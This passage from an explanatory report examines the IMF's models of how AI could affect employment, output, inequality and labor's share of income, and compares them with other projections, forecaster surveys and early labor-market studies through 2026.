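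The results also depend heavily on the choice of 2.5 for the elasticity. Brollo and colleagues took that value from earlier modeling of robots by Berg, Buffie and Zanna, although the estimate they cite for software is 1.7. A fourfold rise in productivity multiplies the income ratio by 8 when the elasticity is 2.5, but only by 2.6 when it is 1.7. With input prices fixed, labor's share in the affected sector would fall by about 6 points at the lower value instead of 18. Neither elasticity comes from data on generative AI, so the model can't be used to determine how much displacement a given improvement in AI would cause.

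### The run for poorer countries

Brollo and colleagues assumed a smaller and slower shock in developing economies, so their simulation provides no new evidence for it. They compared a country that does nothing with two that respond. One provides more support, starting two and a half years after the shock. The other provides less and waits five years to start helping workers retrain. Over 15 years, the stronger and faster response kept unemployment and the loss of consumption lower. Poorer countries are less able to respond this way because many of their people work informally, outside unemployment insurance, and their budgets are tighter. Their households also have less wealth to live on between jobs, so each unit of support could do more good than in a rich country.

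The note also warns that developing economies could lose work and tax revenue if companies move labor-intensive production back to rich countries. The model has no foreign trade, so the simulation omits this risk and may understate the shock for countries that depend on exports.

### The projection behind the 20 percent

The 20 percent fall in employment is an input to the simulation rather than a finding. Brollo and colleagues chose a productivity shock large enough to produce it. They justified the figure with the McKinsey Global Institute's 2023 report *Generative AI and the future of work in America*, which projected that automation could take over tasks accounting for 29.5 percent of US work hours by 2030, compared with 21.5 percent without generative AI.

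These are shares of working time. If software takes over a fifth of an accountant's tasks, the accountant may spend the time on other tasks or work fewer hours, without any job disappearing. In the June model, people either have a job or don't, so all automated work becomes lost jobs. Brollo and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch in a footnote. The McKinsey Global Institute did not predict total employment, but it expected the worst-hit of its 17 job categories to shrink by 18 percent between 2022 and 2030, and said the categories most exposed to generative AI, such as science and technology jobs, could keep growing. In the June model, half of the economy loses 20 percent of its jobs, although over a longer period.

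The McKinsey figures cover the whole economy, while the model applies its 20 percent to only one of two sectors, which amounts to about 10 percent of all jobs. The calibration could therefore overstate automation in the affected sector and understate it across the economy. It also isn't specific to generative AI, which accounts for only 8 of the 29.5 percentage points.

In *Agents, robots, and us*, McKinsey's Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025) estimated that existing technology could in theory automate 57 percent of US work hours. Unlike McKinsey's 2023 figure, this estimate does not account for the pace of adoption. The researchers stressed that it was not a forecast of job losses and that adoption could take decades. Using 57 percent instead of 20 in the June model would repeat the confusion between hours and jobs on a larger scale.

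### What the model leaves out

The model's favorable final outcome for employment depends on one sector always needing people and on displaced workers eventually being able to do its jobs. If AI advanced in both sectors at once, workers would have no unaffected sector to move to, so omitting this possibility makes the outcome look better for them. The model also omits the complementarity in the January note, which makes the outcome look worse. In the model, AI never makes workers better at their own jobs or creates new kinds of work, so they gain only through higher demand elsewhere.

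Unemployment rises only temporarily in the June model, while in some other models it can stay high. Wang and Wong's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* also models job search, but its AI learns from the workers who use it. The AI makes them more productive at first and eventually displaces them if they and their employers can't agree on a new wage. The economy can end up without AI, with some AI and permanently higher unemployment, or with unlimited AI, lasting growth and little effect on employment.

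Fornaro and Wolf, in *Macroeconomic policies for AI*, describe how automation could cause unemployment by reducing spending. Workers spend a large part of their income, so when automation moves income from workers to owners, total demand may fall and cause a slump even as the economy's capacity grows. Central banks could turn the slump into a boom by cutting interest rates, although AI would make it harder for them to keep both inflation and unemployment low.

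### The case on inequality

The June model yields no measure of inequality. All employed workers in a sector have the same skills, so the model can't show whether AI narrows the gap between clerks and managers, as some of the British scenarios do. In slides on the note, *AI and Role of Fiscal Policies*, Dabla-Norris (2025) described the consumption of the "poorest", who in the model are the unemployed, as falling during the transition.

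Brollo and colleagues argued that if automation moves income from labor to capital, inequality will rise because capital income is more concentrated. In European countries, the top tenth of capital earners receive 60 to 95 percent of all capital income, while the top tenth of labor earners receive 20 to 30 percent of all labor income. If 5 percent of national income moved to capital, as in the half-size run, the top tenth of capital earners would receive between 3 and 4.75 percent of national income from that shift.

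This argument is convincing that overall inequality would rise, but the European data don't show by how much. They rank people separately by each kind of income, so the top tenth for capital income may not be the same people as the top tenth for wages. A retired investor, for example, may have a high capital income and no wages. US tax data fill part of this gap because they rank people by total income, and they show that capital gains go mostly to people with the highest incomes. The model of Rockall and colleagues, which does include a distribution of wealth, also supports the argument, because wealth inequality rises in every version.

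Brollo and colleagues expected dominant AI firms to add to the concentration by charging more than competition would allow. Their simulation doesn't capture this, because its firms return to the same markup once prices have adjusted. Aum and Shin estimate that in Korea, software affected the labor share as much through rising markups as through substitution, so the June model may understate how much income moves to the owners of firms.

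## How the projections compare with other forecasts and with events up to late 2026

According to Brollo and colleagues, published projections of AI's effect on output ranged from a doubling in 15 years to a rise of 1 to 2 percent in ten years. The British scenarios, with gains of 10 to 16 percent, fall in between.

### The highest and lowest projections of 2024

The doubling comes from Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines take over increasingly complex ones. As long as some tasks need people, the number of workers limits growth, because each extra machine adds less than the one before. If machines can do every task, that limit disappears, and growth speeds up because machines produce the income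 that pays for more machines.

If human work has a maximum complexity and AI reaches it, wages collapse and almost all income goes to capital. Wages may keep rising if there are always enough tasks too complex to automate.

The lowest projection is Daron Acemoglu's, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. It uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which says that a small improvement in one activity helps the whole economy in proportion to that activity's share of total costs:

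gain in total factor productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Acemoglu took about 20 percent of tasks to be exposed to AI, but expected firms to find it profitable within ten years in less than a quarter of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. With an average cost saving of 14.4 percent on those tasks, productivity rises by 0.66 percent over the decade. Output rises somewhat more because firms also invest, but Acemoglu still expected labor's share of income to fall. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* that the productivity estimate was about 0.55 percent by June 2026.

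According to an article from MIT Sloan, Acemoglu has said the result would change if AI affected a larger fraction of tasks or got better at making discoveries, such as new drugs. The first change alone would not bring the estimate close to the IMF's. Even if firms used AI profitably in all the exposed tasks, the formula would give 2.9 percent.

Larger savings per task matter too. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) repeats the calculation with all the exposed tasks and a productivity gain of 175 percent on each, and gets 20 percent over ten years. But the paper uses a productivity gain where Acemoglu used a cost saving. A worker who becomes 175 percent more productive needs 64 percent less time per task, and with that saving the same formula gives about 7 percent.

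Annual rates make the 2024 projections easier to compare.

| Projection | Annual rate, percent | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh: output doubles in 15 years | 4.7 | Total growth |
| Cazzaniga and colleagues: output rises 16 percent | 1.5, if it takes ten years | Gain over an economy without AI |
| Cazzaniga and colleagues: output rises 10 percent | 1.0, if it takes ten years | Gain over an economy without AI |
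| Acemoglu: output rises 1 to 2 percent in ten years | 0.1 to 0.2 | Gain over an economy without AI |

The top row includes growth that would have happened anyway. An economy growing by 2 percent a year without AI would be 35 percent larger after 15 years, so a doubling would mean that AI had made it about 49 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. The June note's baseline, a gain of roughly 40 percent over about 15 years, is therefore close to the top of the range that Brollo and colleagues cite, while their half-size run is close to the middle.

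The half-size run produces an output gain similar to the January note's because Brollo and colleagues scaled it to a similar fall in the labor income share. When capital's share grows and the rate of return changes little, the economy must have more capital, which raises output. Two models with the same fall in labor's share therefore tend to produce similar output gains.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

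For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used a survey rather than a single model. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Participants gave an overall forecast for the US economy, then separate forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

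The economists gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance on average, and slow progress 39 percent. Their median forecast for GDP growth was 2.5 percent a year, barely above the recent rate. Under rapid progress, they forecast only 3.3 percent for the years to 2030 and 3.5 percent for the late 2040s, because they expected slow adoption, an aging population and shortages of energy and chips. The AI specialists expected 5.3 percent in the late 2040s in that scenario.

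The economists expected more people to leave the labor force than to become unemployed. They forecast that participation, the share of adults who have or seek work, would fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 58.3 percent in 2050, or to 55 percent if AI advances rapidly. Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI in the rapid case. Unemployment rises only to 6 percent, since people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. The June note's model doesn't allow for people leaving the labor force.

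The economists also expected labor's share of income to fall from 55.5 percent to 50 percent by 2050, the same 5.5-point drop that Cazzaniga and colleagues assumed. But the economists didn't attribute all of it to AI. They forecast 52 percent under slow AI progress, so faster progress explains only about two points of the expected fall. Under rapid progress, they forecast 45 percent.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the wide range of forecasts largely to AI researchers expecting AGI while most economists don't. Karger and colleagues, however, found that their respondents disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about whether it would arrive. Both findings can be true, because the first concerns published projections and the second concerns people answering the same questions. Korinek and Suh assume AI that can do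 everything, while Acemoglu assumes AI that is profitable in a twentieth of tasks, so much of the gap between their projections comes from different assumptions about AI itself.

The survey's sample is a weakness. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and the final sample contained 121. The participating economists were younger and more often European than those invited, although reweighting for experience and region changed the results little.

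Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, put modest and extreme outcomes into one model. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published it in September 2026. The model splits US workers into cognitive occupations, which employ 62 percent of them, and all others. Three of its inputs largely determine output by 2030:

| Input for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
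|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI can affect, percent | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Share of that work in which people use AI, percent | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Productivity gain where they use it (logarithm) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| **Resulting GDP gain over no AI, percent** | **1.6** | **8.3** | **32.4** |

The three inputs are 2.5, 3 and 2.7 times as large in the extreme column as in the modest one. Multiplied together, these factors equal about 20, and the GDP gain is also about 20 times as large. A forecaster who is somewhat more optimistic about each input can therefore project a much larger total, which helps explain the spread among the 2024 projections.

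The extreme scenario also assumes that AI does 90 percent of its work without a person, that it creates no new tasks for people, and that displaced workers struggle to change occupation. Pay in cognitive jobs ends up 11.5 percent lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in other jobs ends up 34 percent higher. In the June note's baseline, by contrast, workers' moves between sectors eventually raise pay generally. The results differ partly because Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, before most workers have had time to move. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) puts unemployment in the extreme scenario at nearly 12 percent and the fall in white-collar employment at more than 20 percent.

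A third approach is to assume the economic effects and work out what governments might do about them. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, did this for the US federal budget over 30 years. They attached no probabilities to their four scenarios:

1. AI adds half a percentage point a year to business productivity growth, and everyone's income rises in proportion.
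2. Growth is the same, but all the extra income goes to the top fifth of earners.
3. As in the second scenario, but about 3 million people are out of work at any given time because of AI.
4. Productivity growth rises by a full point, job losses are larger and permanent, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the top fifth.

Dynan and colleagues assume that other labor or extra capital makes up for the job losses, so the losses don't reduce output. The scenarios therefore provide no evidence on how many jobs a given rate of growth would eliminate.

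| Scenario | Growth, percent a year | Jobs | Labor income share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues: economists' overall forecast | 2.5 in total | Participation 58.3 percent in 2050 | 50 percent in 2050 |
| Karger and colleagues: economists, rapid AI | 3.5 in total | Participation 55 percent in 2050 | 45 percent in 2050 |
| Korinek and colleagues: modest | 0.3 from AI | Unemployment up 0.1 points | Falls |
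| Korinek and colleagues: substantial | 1.3 from AI | Cognitive employment down 4 percent | Falls |
| Korinek and colleagues: extreme | 4.8 from AI | Unemployment nearly 12 percent | 45 percent in 2030 |
| Dynan and colleagues: first and second | 0.5 from AI | No losses | Unchanged |
| Dynan and colleagues: third | 0.5 from AI | Unemployment up 1 point, participation down 1 | Unchanged |
| Dynan and colleagues: fourth | 1.0 from AI | Unemployment up 2 points, participation down 4 | About 44 percent after 30 years |

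The rates for Korinek and colleagues are averages over the six years from 2024, but almost all the differences between their scenarios appear after 2027. In the extreme scenario, total growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030. The 44 percent in the last row is labor's share of output (60 out of 135) if labor earns 60 out of every 100 without AI and output reaches 135 with all the extra going to capital.

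The most disruptive scenario in each exercise puts labor's share near 45 percent, a much larger fall than the 5.5 points in the IMF's work. The consequences for workers differ widely. The economists in the survey expected the median household's real income to rise faster with rapid AI, from about $81,000 in 2023 to $100,000 by 2050. In the fourth scenario of Dynan and colleagues, workers who keep their jobs gain only better public services, and those who lose their jobs are worse off.

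Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, give no forecast of growth, jobs or the labor share. They argue that the outcome depends on the kind of AI that firms build. In one of their examples, an airline could buy a system that guides untrained people through aircraft repairs, or one that helps certified mechanics diagnose harder faults. Both systems assist workers, but the first makes the mechanics' training less valuable, while the second makes it more valuable.

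The IMF's complementarity index counts AI's assistance as protection for workers in highly skilled jobs. But if that assistance also lets less-trained people do those jobs, pay could fall even while employment holds up. Acemoglu and colleagues think AI will more often work with experts than replace them, because it has to be nearly flawless to replace an expert but not to assist one. That part of their argument weakens as AI becomes more reliable.

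The IMF moved from single estimates toward scenarios. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) reported on a workshop the IMF held in December 2025. Two of the June note's seven authors took part in the work, Dabla-Norris by guiding it and Nguyen as a co-author. About 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts discussed two five-year paths. Both assumed that AI would be able to do a wide range of cognitive and manual work by the early 2030s, and they differed only in the speed of adoption.

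On the slower path, regulation and public resistance hold AI back in some industries. Older workers keep their jobs more often than younger ones, and some discouraged workers leave the labor force. On the faster path, workers are displaced sooner and across the economy. Participants expected substantial productivity gains on both paths, with capital owners taking a large share, but the exercise produced no estimates for growth, jobs or labor's share of income. Barhoumi and colleagues suggested that future budget analysis include lasting falls in that share.

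In their note, Barhoumi and colleagues also cite a forthcoming paper on AI by Dabla-Norris, Garcia-Macia and Nguyen, *From Insurance to Reallocation*, for the view that governments should help workers move to new jobs through retraining, better job matching and wage insurance, rather than try to slow the technology.

### AI's capabilities and the job market since 2024

AI models have become more useful for office work. In experiments with consulting, data analysis and management tasks, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* found that tasks took 8 percent less time with each year of progress in the leading models. The models have also become much cheaper to use. Barhoumi and colleagues report that prices for some have fallen by more than 99 percent.

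Better and cheaper models make it less plausible that firms will find AI profitable in as few tasks as Acemoglu assumes. But adoption depends on more than price and quality. Participants in the IMF workshop said that uncertain regulation, organizational inertia and a lack of trust were also holding adoption back.

AI use in the economy is far behind what AI can do. Korinek and colleagues cite a US Census Bureau survey in which 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect about 14 percent of all work and that people used it in about a tenth of that, which implies that AI played a part in about 1.4 percent of all work. Large effects on total employment would be surprising at that level. Their absence so far doesn't rule out the more disruptive of the three scenarios from Korinek and colleagues, all of which have the same AI use in mid-2026.

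Some effects could still show up early in the most exposed occupations, and Karger and colleagues review several studies that looked for them. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in these occupations fell 13 percent relative to other workers after generative AI spread. They found little effect on older workers. This fits the idea that AI does the simpler work of beginners, but it doesn't show that AI caused the decline, because employers who face higher borrowing costs or overhired earlier may also cut entry-level jobs first.

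Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) tested this more directly. They found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was no larger in firms that had adopted generative AI. This is the best evidence against AI as the main cause, because it is based on use rather than exposure. Still, firms choose whether to adopt AI, and a firm that hasn't adopted it may postpone hiring because it expects to adopt it later.

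Timing also counts against a simple AI explanation. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes work by Iscenko and Millet (2026), who found that job advertisements fell more in exposed occupations but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release that November. They think rising interest rates match the timing better, and Frank and colleagues (2026) found similar results. Something other than ChatGPT therefore began the decline, though AI may have added to it later.

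Gimbel and colleagues (2025) found that the shares of US workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI had stayed broadly stable. This is evidence against a large general shift, but workforce-wide figures could hide losses among a small group such as recent graduates. They also can't separate AI's effect from other forces that work against it.

Davis (2026) found that employment in highly exposed sectors had lagged the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there had not fallen. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that wages in exposed roles had risen, perhaps because firms kept fewer but more experienced people. Neither result isolates the effect of AI. If AI is part of the cause, the early evidence fits the June note's model, in which displaced workers lose their jobs, better than the January model, in which everyone stays employed and displacement lowers pay.
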